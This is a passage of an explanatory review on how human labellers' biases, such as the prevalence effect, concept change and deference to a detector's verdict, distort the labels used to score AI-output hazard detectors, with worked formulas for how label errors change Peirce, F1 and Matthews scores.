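Labelling companies often include test items with known answers so that they can tell workers whether they were right and reward the best ones. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied whether the mix of test items changes how people label the other items.

Epping and colleagues ran the experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants had to recognise blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of those were blasts for every participant. The remaining third were test items, each followed by the correct answer. Blasts made up 20% of the test items for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% mix raised the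 share of blasts among all the images a participant saw from 20% to only 30%, but "blast" was now the correct answer in half of the feedback. Under each mix, one group answered yes or no and another used a slider to give a probability.

When 20% of the test items were blasts, individual participants missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images without feedback were the same in both conditions.

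Combining nine people's answers reduced the errors but left a clear bias. Under the 20% mix, combined yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of blasts. Averaged probabilities missed fewer, because a participant who thinks "40%" adds more to the average than one who thinks "2%", though both would answer "no".

Combining several people's judgments can even increase the share of hazards missed. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. The average student missed 51.1% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because students misjudged blasts more often than not.

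The errors leaned in a consistent direction, which made them partly correctable. Since the test items had known answers, Epping and colleagues could use them to fit a correction that turns a stated probability *p* into a better one, *f*:

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *β*

Under the 20% mix, fitting *α* and *β* separately for each participant raised individual misses to about 60%. But refitting them after averaging across nine participants worked well. In one such set of averages, about three quarters of the images with a value between 2/7 and 3/7 were blasts, so the correction moved many of them above one half. The combined labels then missed about 9% of blasts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

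Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the combined labels and compared the classifiers' answers with specialists' labels. The classifiers mostly repeated the pattern in their training labels. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% mix missed 24% of blasts, slightly less than the 28% missed in the labels. If this also happens with text, a detector trained on labels from cautious judges will tend to miss the kinds of hazard that the judges missed, and a test labelled by the same judges won't reveal most of these misses.

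Balanced feedback with the 50% mix suits a stream where one item in five is a target, but for a company labeling AI outputs at a base rate of 1%, it carries a risk that the experiment couldn't reveal. If the feedback raised the judges' false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, they would wrongly label as hazardous 9,900 of the 99,000 safe outputs in a batch of 100,000, nearly ten times the number of real hazards. Earlier work found the same trade-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also caused more false alarms.

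Epping and colleagues recommend using separate items for feedback and for monitoring. The feedback items can include enough targets to counter the bias, while the monitoring items keep the real mix of targets and non-targets and are used to measure how often people err. This seems sensible for AI outputs too, although the experiment covered one medical task and two mixes. Epping and colleagues name content moderation as a field where the bias may differ in strength or form.

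### When clear cases run out, the category can widen

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite error, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Participants looked at dots ranging from purple to blue and decided whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, they judged more faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare.

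In the experiment that most resembles labelling AI outputs, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short written research proposals. One proposal in three was clearly unethical at the start, and about one in 24 at the end. Others were ambiguous, such as a proposal to give people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching. Participants rejected more of the ambiguous proposals towards the end than at the start. A second group, for whom the mix stayed constant, showed no such increase.

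Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In their dot experiments, it persisted when they warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

The prevalence effect leads labellers to mark hazards as safe, while concept change leads them to mark safe outputs as hazards. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both errors with one task. Participants judged blue and purple dots while the share of blue fell from 50% to 10%. As blue became rare, they called fewer dots blue if they got feedback after every answer, and more if they got none. Their ability to tell the colours apart (*d′*) hardly changed in either case.

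Lyu and colleagues think that feedback changes what judges notice. A judge with feedback notices mistakes, and when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms. For example, at a base rate of 1%, a judge who errs on 10% of hazards and 10% of safe outputs makes 99 false alarms for every miss. The natural response is to say "yes" less often. A judge without feedback notices only a long run of "no" answers and may suspect they are being too lenient, which would naturally lead them to say "yes" more often.

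Concept change is the less reliable of the two effects. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people without feedback drifted slightly towards saying yes, but the drift wasn't statistically significant. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite experiments that found the effect in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They argue that social context may determine where the effect appears.

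Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review what earlier experiments found under different conditions. With their own results added, the pattern looks like this:

| What people know while judging | How they judge when targets become rare |
|---|---|
| **They get feedback after every answer** | More cautiously, on almost every kind of task |
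| **No feedback, but they know targets are rare** | More cautiously |
| **Neither, and the category is vague (colours, ethics)** | More liberally, so the category widens |
| **Neither, and the standard is somewhat clearer (faces, cells)** | With little change, or more liberally in some studies |

Judges can stay cautious after the conditions that made them cautious have changed. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, people who had just received feedback while judging cells when blasts were rare stayed cautious after the feedback stopped, even though blasts were common again.

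None of these experiments used AI outputs, but labelling projects differ in the same ways. Judges resemble the people in the first row of the table if they apply a precise policy and often see test items. They resemble those in the third row if they decide without feedback whether answers are "harmful" while the developer makes each chatbot version safer than the last. If these judges' idea of harm widens as clear cases disappear, they could report a steady rate of harmful answers while the true rate falls.

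### Experts shift less, but they still shift

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe showed the same cells to 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. The professionals were right 80% of the time and the novices 68%. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% and participants got feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast, though the professionals shifted less. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood smears a year also shifted. One group of professionals tended to answer "no" from the first trials, perhaps because they are used to seeing mostly healthy blood.

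Results from other tasks are mixed. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect fake identity documents when fakes are rare. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rare lesions were no harder to catch than common ones, even for novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Experts also disagree. Three specialists in blood diseases had classified the 748 cell images that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used, and all three agreed on only 547. The "correct" answers in these experiments are therefore also imperfect reference labels.

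In the study described earlier, members of the public accepted most of the medical answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy, which is the clearest sign of a gap between lay and expert judges of AI outputs. Hiring more lay judges won't help much if most of them miss the same fluently worded mistakes. Lay judges may also make the opposite error, such as labelling a harmless procedure as a hazard because it mentions an alarming chemical. Which error is more common probably depends on the subject.

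### Disagreement about AI outputs

Judges of AI outputs agree well on some tasks and poorly on others. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked two people and two language models to grade the same random sample of answers to questions about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, and the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. One of the models refused to grade 12 of the answers, so its kappa may leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

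Agreement was lower in two studies described earlier, one on the overall harm of answers to scientific questions and one on mental-health counselling. Judges seem to agree more when they check something specific, such as whether a procedure could be carried out, than when they weigh several kinds of harm against each other.

Some disagreement among judges reflects their backgrounds. In *BiasX* (2023), a study of people who moderated toxic posts in English, more liberal participants labelled both easy and hard examples more accurately than more conservative ones. The study took a US perspective and used posts rather than AI outputs. It also measured accuracy against existing labels, so part of the gap could reflect shared opinions if the people who made those labels leaned liberal. Judges recruited from one social group may likewise show high agreement because they share opinions. Some outputs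 may have no single right label, which is a separate problem from error.

### What agreement can show

If two judges apply the same definition to one output and label it differently, at least one of them is wrong, provided the definition settles the case. Low agreement is therefore a reliable sign of mistakes, but high agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because judges can agree on a wrong answer.

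How much accuracy a given kappa implies depends on whether the judges err independently. Suppose two judges have the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated among hazards and among safe outputs. Kappa then equals the square of each judge's Matthews correlation with the facts. With base rate *p*, Peirce score *J* and a share *m* of outputs that each judge labels hazardous, it is

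*κ* = *p*(1 − *p*) *J*² / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

If two judges each catch 90% of hazards and mislabel 1% of safe outputs, their kappa is 0.80 when half of the outputs are hazards but 0.42 when 1% are, even though the judges are equally good in both cases. Judges who reach a kappa of 0.80 on a benchmark full of dangerous answers may therefore score lower on ordinary traffic, where a kappa of 0.42 doesn't prove that they are careless.

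Suppose that both judges overlook the same 400 of the example's 1,000 hazards and label everything else correctly. They agree on all 100,000 outputs, so kappa is 1, but each has a hit rate of only 60%. The biases described above could all produce some of this agreement on wrong labels, since judges who share a queue, a briefing and a level of training are likely to make mistakes on the same outputs.

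An automated judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other may be accurate, or it may have learned their mistakes. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found such a case in ratings of classroom teaching, where even expert raters were unreliable. Some models looked better than humans by the usual measures, but methods that allowed for errors in the human ratings showed that the models relied on spurious correlations and that both models and humans had racial biases.

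### Seeing the detector's verdict first

Judges sometimes see whether the detector flagged an output before they label it. This saves time, but it also affects what they expect to find, because hazards are much more common among flagged outputs than among the rest. In the running example, 48% of flagged outputs are hazards, compared with about 0.1% of those the detector passed.

The prevalence effect suggests that judges would too readily label flagged outputs hazardous and the rest safe. They would confirm some of the detector's false alarms and overlook some of its misses. Both errors would make the labels agree with the detector more than they should.

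Work in other fields suggests that a detector's output could influence human judges, but none of the studies cited here measures how far a judge of AI outputs would follow a detector. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe a study that gave three groups of radiologists different information about how common disease was in the same set of chest X-rays. The information didn't significantly change how many abnormal images the radiologists caught, but it lowered the share of normal images they correctly called normal. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the influences on the prevalence effect. Hardy estimated that adding a GPT model's labels to a process in which humans rate teaching would make the ratings worse.

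Testers can easily avoid the problem by hiding the verdict and mixing flagged and passed outputs in one queue. If the queue contains only flagged outputs, judges who know this will expect hazards even when the verdict is hidden.

### The biases compared

Adding judges helps most when their errors differ from person to person, and little when they all err on the same outputs. The table therefore lists how each bias varies between outputs and how far judges are likely to share it. Several entries are inferences from experiments that didn't use AI outputs.

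| Bias | Direction of error | Does it vary by output? | Do judges share it? | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence effect** | More misses, fewer false alarms | Yes, probably strongest for unclear cases and very rare kinds of hazard | Yes, if they get similar feedback or expect hazards to be rare | Visual search, medical images and identity checks; no AI outputs |
| **Concept change** | More false alarms, fewer misses | Yes, mainly borderline cases | Probably, if they all see clear cases become rarer | Colours, shapes, faces and research proposals; no AI outputs |
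| **Haste** | More misses | Less than the others | Partly: rarity speeds everyone up, but slips are individual | Visual search; no AI outputs |
| **Lack of expertise** | Misses when a dangerous answer sounds sensible, false alarms when a harmless one sounds alarming | Yes, mainly technical outputs | Yes, among people with similar training | Blood cells, and medical answers from GPT-3 |
| **Background and values** | Either | Probably, mainly borderline cases | Within a social group, less so between groups | Moderation of toxic posts; no AI outputs |
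| **Seeing the detector's verdict** | Towards the verdict: false alarms on flagged outputs, misses on the rest | Yes, it follows the flags | Yes, if they all see the verdict | Inferred from radiology and visual search; no AI outputs |

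## How do the judges' mistakes change the scores?

When the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the Peirce score and F1 usually come out too low, and they can be much too low when hazards are rare. Judges who miss 20% of hazards and mislabel 2% of safe outputs would cut the example detector's Peirce score from 0.89 to 0.25 and its F1 from 0.62 to 0.32. Mistakes that the detector and the judges share raise both scores, sometimes above their true values. For example, a detector that copied the judges' labels exactly would get a perfect score.

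### The example with imperfect labels

The usual example has 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are hazards. Suppose first that the label errors are independent of the detector's flags. This means the judges overlook the same share of hazards whether or not the detector flagged them, and mislabel the same share of safe outputs whether or not the detector flagged them.

The judges correctly label 800 hazards, and they also call 1,980 safe outputs hazardous. That makes 2,780 outputs labelled hazardous, and 71% of those labels are wrong. A tester who compares flags with labels gets this table:

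| | Labelled hazardous | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 740 | 1,150 | 1,890 |
| **Passed** | 2,040 | 96,070 | 98,110 |
| **Total** | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,040 outputs counted as missed hazards are hazards. The other 1,960 are safe outputs that the detector correctly passed but the judges mislabelled. The detector's apparent hit rate is therefore 740 / 2,780, or 27%, although its true hit rate is 90%. Its apparent false-alarm rate is 1.2%, close to the true 1%, because almost everything labelled safe is safe.

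### The apparent Peirce score is the true one times a Clayton score

Let *t* be the share of hazards among outputs labelled hazardous, and *u* the share of hazards among outputs labelled safe. In the example, *t* is 800 / 2,780, or 0.288, and *u* is 200 / 97,220, or 0.002.

The outputs labelled hazardous are a mixture. The detector flags the hazards in it at its true hit rate *H* and the safe outputs at its true false-alarm rate *F*, so

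apparent hit rate = *tH* + (1 − *t*)*F*

This step needs independence. If the detector were better at catching the hazards that the judges recognised than the ones they overlooked, its hit rate within the mixture would be higher than *H*. The same reasoning for outputs labelled safe gives

apparent false-alarm rate = *uH* + (1 − *u*)*F*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

apparent Peirce score = (*t* − *u*)(*H* − *F*)

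The first factor is the Clayton score of the judges' labels, which is the share of hazards among outputs they labelled hazardous minus the share among the rest. Here it is 0.288 − 0.002 = 0.286. The second factor is the true Peirce score, 0.89, so the product is 0.286 × 0.89 = 0.25.

The Clayton score appears here because the tester sorts outputs into two groups by the judges' labels. The larger the share of correct labels in each group, the more of the detector's skill the test measures.

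Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove an equivalent result for the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. They write *α* for the share of wrong labels among the positives (1 − *t*) and *β* for the share among the negatives (*u*):

apparent balanced error = (1 − *α* − *β*) × true balanced error + (*α* + *β*) / 2

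The Peirce score is 1 minus twice the balanced error. After this substitution, the added term cancels, leaving the product above, with 1 − *α* − *β* as the Clayton score. Menon and colleagues, who studied training classifiers on bad labels, credit Blum and Mitchell (1998) with the case in which each class has its own fixed rate of label errors. They also show that label errors affect the area under the ROC curve, a common measure for detectors that output a score, by multiplying its distance from the chance level of 0.5 by the same factor. In the example, a detector that ranked every hazard above every safe output would appear to have an area of 0.64 instead of its true value of 1.

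If *H* − *F* is 1, as it is for a perfect detector, the apparent Peirce score equals the Clayton score of the labels. In the example, a perfect detector would score only 0.29, and its F1 would be 0.42. Forecasters have argued about whether a score should behave like this. Mittermaier and Stephenson's *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty* summarises Neill Bowler's 2006 argument that the quality of the observation network shouldn't affect a score, so a perfect forecast should still score as perfect when the observations contain errors. The ordinary Peirce score falls far short of that requirement here.

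In *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, Bowler (2007) says his method for two-by-two tables assumes that the tester knows how large the observation errors tend to be. It also assumes that the errors are independent of the forecast, the observed value and one another. He notes that the errors are difficult to estimate.

### The Peirce score now depends on the base rate

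The Clayton score of the labels can be written in terms of the judges' own Peirce score, which is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78:

Clayton score of labels = *p*(1 − *p*) × 0.78 / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

Here *p* is the base rate and *m* is the share of outputs labelled hazardous. The table keeps the detector and the judges fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Share labelled hazardous | Perfect detector's apparent Peirce | Example detector's apparent Peirce (true 0.89) | True F1 | Apparent F1 |
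|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| **10%** | 9.8% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| **1%** | 2.8% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| **0.1%** | 2.1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

With perfect labels, the Peirce score was 0.89 in every row, and this stability was a large part of its appeal. With these judges, it falls from 0.72 in the first row to 0.03 in the last, a factor of about 21, while the apparent F1 falls by a factor of about 14. The steep drop starts at a base rate of about 2.4%, where these judges' false labels begin to outnumber their true ones.

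That weakens the case for using the Peirce score to monitor a detector over time. If hazards rise from 1% to 2% of traffic and nothing else changes, the apparent Peirce score rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and the apparent F1 from 0.32 to 0.46. Someone looking at either score could easily think the detector had improved.

The share labelled hazardous is also a poor estimate of the true hazard rate, as the second column shows. Between the last two rows, the true rate falls by a factor of ten, but the share labelled hazardous falls only from 2.8% to 2.1%. This share follows the formula given earlier for the share that an automated judge flags. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses that formula to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a set limit when the judge is imperfect.

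Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same dependence on the base rate in simulations. His classifier had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, for a true Peirce score of 0.60. He scored it against reference labels with 2%, 10% or 18% errors. With 10% independent errors and a base rate of 10%, the apparent specificity was 0.79, close to the true value of 0.80. But half of the positive labels were wrong, so by the formula above the apparent hit rate is 0.50 and the apparent Peirce score is 0.29. At a base rate of 50%, the same classifier and error rate give a Peirce score of 0.48.

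### False labels do most of the damage

The judges in the example make two kinds of error, and for rare hazards the effects are very unequal. At a base rate of 1%:

| Judges' errors | Apparent Peirce | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| **Miss 20% of hazards** | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| **Mislabel 2% of safe outputs** | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| **Both** | 0.25 | 0.32 |

If the judges only miss hazards, the 800 they label are a fair sample of all 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of them. The 200 they miss are counted with 99,000 safe outputs, so they hardly change the false-alarm rate. F1 falls more because every missed hazard that the detector caught now counts as a false alarm, and these are added to only 990 real ones.

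Finley's tornado forecasts may be an example. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert point out in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment* that observers in Finley's day certainly didn't see every tornado. Suppose they saw only half, so there were 102 tornadoes instead of 51, and Finley predicted the seen and unseen ones equally well. His true Peirce score would then be 0.53, compared with 0.52 when calculated from the records. But about 56 of his 100 tornado predictions would have been right, instead of 28, and his F1 would rise from 0.37 to 0.55.

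The result also gives a reason to prefer judges who are reluctant to say "hazardous", at least for this purpose. An earlier example compared a judge who catches 90% of hazards and mislabels 10% of safe outputs with the same judge after becoming more reluctant, when those rates fall to 69% and 2%. At a base rate of 1%, the first judge's labels have a Clayton score of 0.08 and the reluctant judge's labels 0.26. Although the reluctant judge overlooks many more hazards, their labels preserve about three times as much of the detector's true Peirce score. This holds only if the overlooked hazards are no harder for the detector to catch than the rest, and in practice they often will be harder.

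*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analysed five medical tests for the gut infection campylobacter on 623 patient samples, about 10% of them infected. One of the five, growing the bacteria in culture, is the usual reference. It missed a fair number of infections but almost never found one that wasn't there. Treating culture as the truth made the other four tests look less sensitive and less specific than they were, partly because infections that they caught and culture missed counted as false alarms. The figures for the tests' true accuracy are estimates from a statistical model of how the tests agree, since nobody knew for certain which patients were infected.

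### Which rankings survive

On one labelled set, if the errors are independent, the judges' mistakes multiply every detector's true Peirce score by the same Clayton score. This lowers the scores but keeps their order, so a tester can still pick the better of two detectors. A detector that does no better than chance still scores zero.

F1 doesn't have this property. A second, more cautious detector might catch 60% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 outputs with a base rate of 1%, it would catch 600 hazards and raise 99 false alarms.

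| | Example detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| **True Peirce** | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| **Apparent Peirce** | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| **True F1** | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| **Apparent F1** | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| **True Matthews correlation** | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| **Apparent Matthews correlation** | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The cautious detector has a higher true F1 than the example detector but a lower apparent F1, because bad labels change how F1 weighs misses against false alarms. A miss lowers F1 (2 − F1) / F1 times as much as a false alarm does, so when bad labels lower every detector's F1, they also make misses count for more. This ratio is 1.8 at the cautious detector's true F1 of 0.71 and 6.2 at its apparent F1 of 0.28. The example detector catches 300 more hazards but raises 891 more false alarms, about three for each extra catch, which is too many at the first ratio and acceptable at the second.

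The Matthews correlation also keeps the detectors in the same order. When errors are independent, a detector's apparent correlation is its true correlation multiplied by the judges' own correlation with the truth, which is 0.47 here and the same for every detector on the set. Testers can therefore still follow the earlier advice to compare automated judges by this measure, but the gaps between scores are smaller, so chance can more easily hide them.

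Noisy labels shift the best threshold for F1 in the same way as they shift the ranking, but they don't change the best threshold for the Peirce score. With true labels, flagging an output improves the Peirce score whenever the output's probability *s* of being a hazard exceeds the base rate of 1%. These judges label the output hazardous with probability 0.02 + 0.78*s*, and the average output with probability 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01. The first probability is higher exactly when *s* exceeds 1%, so a developer who tunes for the Peirce score finds the right threshold without knowing the judges' error rates.

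Now suppose the developer tunes for F1 and considers flagging another 100 outputs, each with a 25% chance of being a hazard. Flagging them would lower the true F1 from 0.623 to 0.619 but raise the apparent F1 from 0.317 to 0.319, so the developer would flag them. Flagging an output raises F1 when its probability of being labeled a hazard exceeds half the current F1. With perfect labels, the output would need more than a 31% chance of being a hazard, but with the judges' labels it needs only more than about 18%.

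Menon and colleagues give strong evidence that the balanced error, and therefore the Peirce score, is essentially the only measure with this immunity when label errors can take any form their model allows. They acknowledge that other measures may share it in special cases. One such case is the Matthews correlation when the errors are independent and the scores come from a single set. They also note that a developer using F1 would first have to know or estimate the label error rates.

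The guarantee covers only detectors tested on the same labelled set, so it doesn't justify comparing scores from different papers. With these judges, a perfect detector tested at a base rate of 1% would score 0.29, lower than the 0.71 the example detector would score at a base rate of 10%.

A detector's place in a ranking can depend on who wrote the labels and how. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) had five commercial language models rate text for toxicity. The usual way to validate such judges is to ask several people for a yes or a no, merge their answers into one label, and pick the model that agrees with it most often. Their method instead allows for people who think both answers are reasonable. The model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. One reason is that people and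 models settle ambiguous cases differently when they have to choose one answer. Some of the apparent error in those labels is legitimate disagreement, so the case doesn't test the formulas above.

### When the detector and the judges make the same mistakes

So far the judges' errors have fallen on flagged and passed outputs alike. If all 990 of the detector's false alarms are instead among the 1,980 safe outputs that the judges mislabel, the judges confirm every one. Adding the 720 correctly labelled catches gives 1,710 flags that agree with the labels, up from 740, even though the detector and the judges have the same error rates as before.

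| How the errors relate | Flags that the labels confirm (of 1,890) | Apparent Peirce | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 740 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| **Half of the false alarms shared** | 1,215 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| **All false alarms shared** | 1,710 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| **All false alarms and all misses shared** | 1,790 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ***True score*** | | 0.89 | 0.62 |

If all the false alarms are shared, the apparent F1 is 0.73, compared with a true F1 of 0.62. If about three quarters of them are shared, the apparent F1 matches the true value, but only by accident. A tester can't tell from the table of flags and labels how many false alarms are shared.

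The Peirce score stays below its true value throughout, but only because these judges label more outputs hazardous (2,780) than the detector flags (1,890). Even if the labels confirmed every flag, the apparent hit rate would be only 1,890 / 2,780, or 68%. In other circumstances the Peirce score can also be too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which 20% of patients have typhoid and the reference test finds half of them, with no false alarms. The test under study has a true sensitivity of 80%, and the published figures imply a true specificity of 90%, for a Peirce score of 0.70. If the two tests' errors are independent, the apparent score is 0.62. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the infected patients, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96% and the Peirce score to 0.80. The reference test then finds mostly patients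 whom the other test also finds, so most of the hard cases aren't counted as infected.

Foody extends this to a classifier with no skill, which catches half of the positive cases and flags half of the negative ones, as a coin toss would. The reference labels are wrong on 30% of each class, always on cases that the classifier also got wrong. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the classifier is right on 50, and the reference shares 30 of its 50 mistakes, so the two agree on 80. The classifier's apparent Peirce score and Matthews correlation are therefore both 0.60.

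The extreme case is a detector that copies the judges, flagging exactly the 2,780 outputs that they label hazardous. Its apparent Peirce score and apparent F1 are both 1.0. It has the judges' true hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 2%, so its true Peirce score is 0.78 and its true F1 is 0.42. A perfect detector tested on the same labels would get an apparent Peirce score of 0.29 and an apparent F1 of 0.42, so a developer who chose between the two detectors by either apparent score would reject the perfect one.

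The Peirce score is therefore no longer guaranteed to rank detectors correctly when a detector shares the judges' errors, even if it shares only some of them. Suppose a third detector catches 800 hazards and raises 990 false alarms, which makes it worse than the example detector, which catches 900 with the same number of false alarms. If half of the third detector's false alarms fall on outputs that the judges mislabel, and the example detector's errors are independent of the judges' errors, the third detector's apparent Peirce score is 0.40 and the example detector's is 0.25.

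*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* shows a version of this problem in forecasting. When observations contain errors, scoring rules designed to reward honest probabilities can favour forecasters who are worse at predicting the truth. A forecaster can score better by predicting the instrument's reading instead of the true value. If the quality of the observations changes over time, the scores can also hide real changes in the forecasts.

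The effect of shared errors is sometimes small. *MetaBayesDTA*, which introduces software for pooling studies of medical tests, analyzes a questionnaire used to detect dementia. When the analysis allowed for errors the questionnaire shared with the reference diagnosis, it estimated a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 71%. Assuming a perfect reference overstated the sensitivity by about two points and understated the specificity by about five, so the apparent Peirce score was about three points too low.

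### Where shared errors come from

The detector and the judges can make the same mistakes without influencing each other if the same outputs are difficult for both. Suppose one safe output in ten looks suspicious, like a chemistry lesson or a scene from a crime novel, and all the detector's false alarms and the judges' false labels fall in that group. The detector flags 10% of these 9,900 outputs and the judges mislabel 20%, independently of each other. Both are then wrong on 198 safe outputs, ten times as many as if their errors were spread over all 99,000. This raises the detector's apparent Peirce score from 0.25 to 0.32 and its apparent F1 from 0.32 to 0.39.

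The same thing happens in weather forecasting whenever a measurement is turned into a yes or a no. In Bowler's example, the event is a wind speed above 10 metres per second, and the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 metres per second. Even if those errors are unrelated to the forecast, they produce a wrong yes or no mainly when the wind speed is close to 10, where forecasts are also most often wrong. The same is probably true of borderline hazards, since many of human judges' biases are strongest in unclear cases.

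*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption (2016)* proves that, for a broad range of label errors that vary from item to item, items more likely to be true positives are still more likely to be labelled positive. A developer with enough data could then still learn the best ranking of outputs from bad labels. But the result concerns the best possible ranking, and a tester usually has to compare two imperfect detectors, one of which may respond to the same misleading words as the judges.

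Training makes this more likely, because classifiers tend to repeat the errors in their training labels, as they did in the blood-cell experiment. If the team that labeled the training data, or another team with the same briefing, also labels the test set, the detector gets credit for repeating the biases it has learned.

Similar tools also make the same mistakes. For the campylobacter tests, the best-fitting statistical model let three tests of the same type share errors. Language models may also share errors. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label quotations from community discussions about COVID vaccination, using 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against people's majority labels, and Llama's was 0.44. Llama's was 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were the reference. The models may share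 mistakes, or the people may have labelled a vague set of themes inconsistently. Either way, a detector built on one language model will probably look better if another language model supplies the reference labels instead of people.

Weather forecasters have measured how strong such a connection can be. They often check a forecast against an "analysis", a reconstruction of the weather that blends observations with a short forecast from the same model. For wind speeds about 1.5 kilometres up, Bowler estimated that the correlation between the errors of the analysis and those of the forecast was 0.83 for forecasts 12 hours ahead and fell steadily to 0.33 at 72 hours. Checking against the analysis also gave a smaller forecast error than checking against weather-balloon measurements, even after he subtracted the balloons' estimated error. He says he may have underestimated the balloons' error,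 which would explain part of the difference. An automated judge built from the same base model as the detector is in a similar position to the analysis.

### Judges who see the flag

Showing the judges the detector's verdict is the most direct way to create shared errors. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels a model had suggested, shown as a line of text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form.

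In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, the majority vote of judges who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions agreed with 40% of them. Other groups, who saw the suggestions, agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. When the researchers scored each model against the labels it had influenced, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.79, even though the models' own labels hadn't changed. On one theme, the role of community organisations in health education, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

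The people who saw GPT-4's suggestions were still paying attention. They failed the built-in check questions no more often than the unaided group and took no less time over each quotation. They also felt more confident in their answers. The suggestions changed how common some themes seemed. The unaided group found four quotations about basing decisions on data, while those who saw the suggestions as text found 19.

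The labellers were crowdworkers judging deliberately subjective themes, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be harder to sway. Labellers following a precise hazard policy might also be less open to suggestion. Still, an increase of more than 0.3 in F1 is larger than most gaps between competing detectors in this field.

Showing judges a good detector's verdicts can make their labels more accurate but still spoil the test. Suppose the judges in the running example see the detector's verdict and defer to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Their hit rate rises from 80% to 85% and their false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the labels improve. But the detector's apparent F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.62, which happens to match its true F1. If the judges defer in 80% of disagreements, the apparent F1 rises to 0.84, so the score now depends mostly on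 how often they defer.

### A score above the ceiling

If a detector's errors are independent of the judges' errors, its apparent Peirce score cannot exceed the Clayton score of the labels. If a detector scores above a tester's estimate of that ceiling, either it shares errors with the judges or the estimate is wrong. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.29, so an apparent score of 0.61 is impossible without shared errors. A score below the ceiling doesn't establish whether the detector shares the judges' errors, because a weak detector can share many of them and still score below it.

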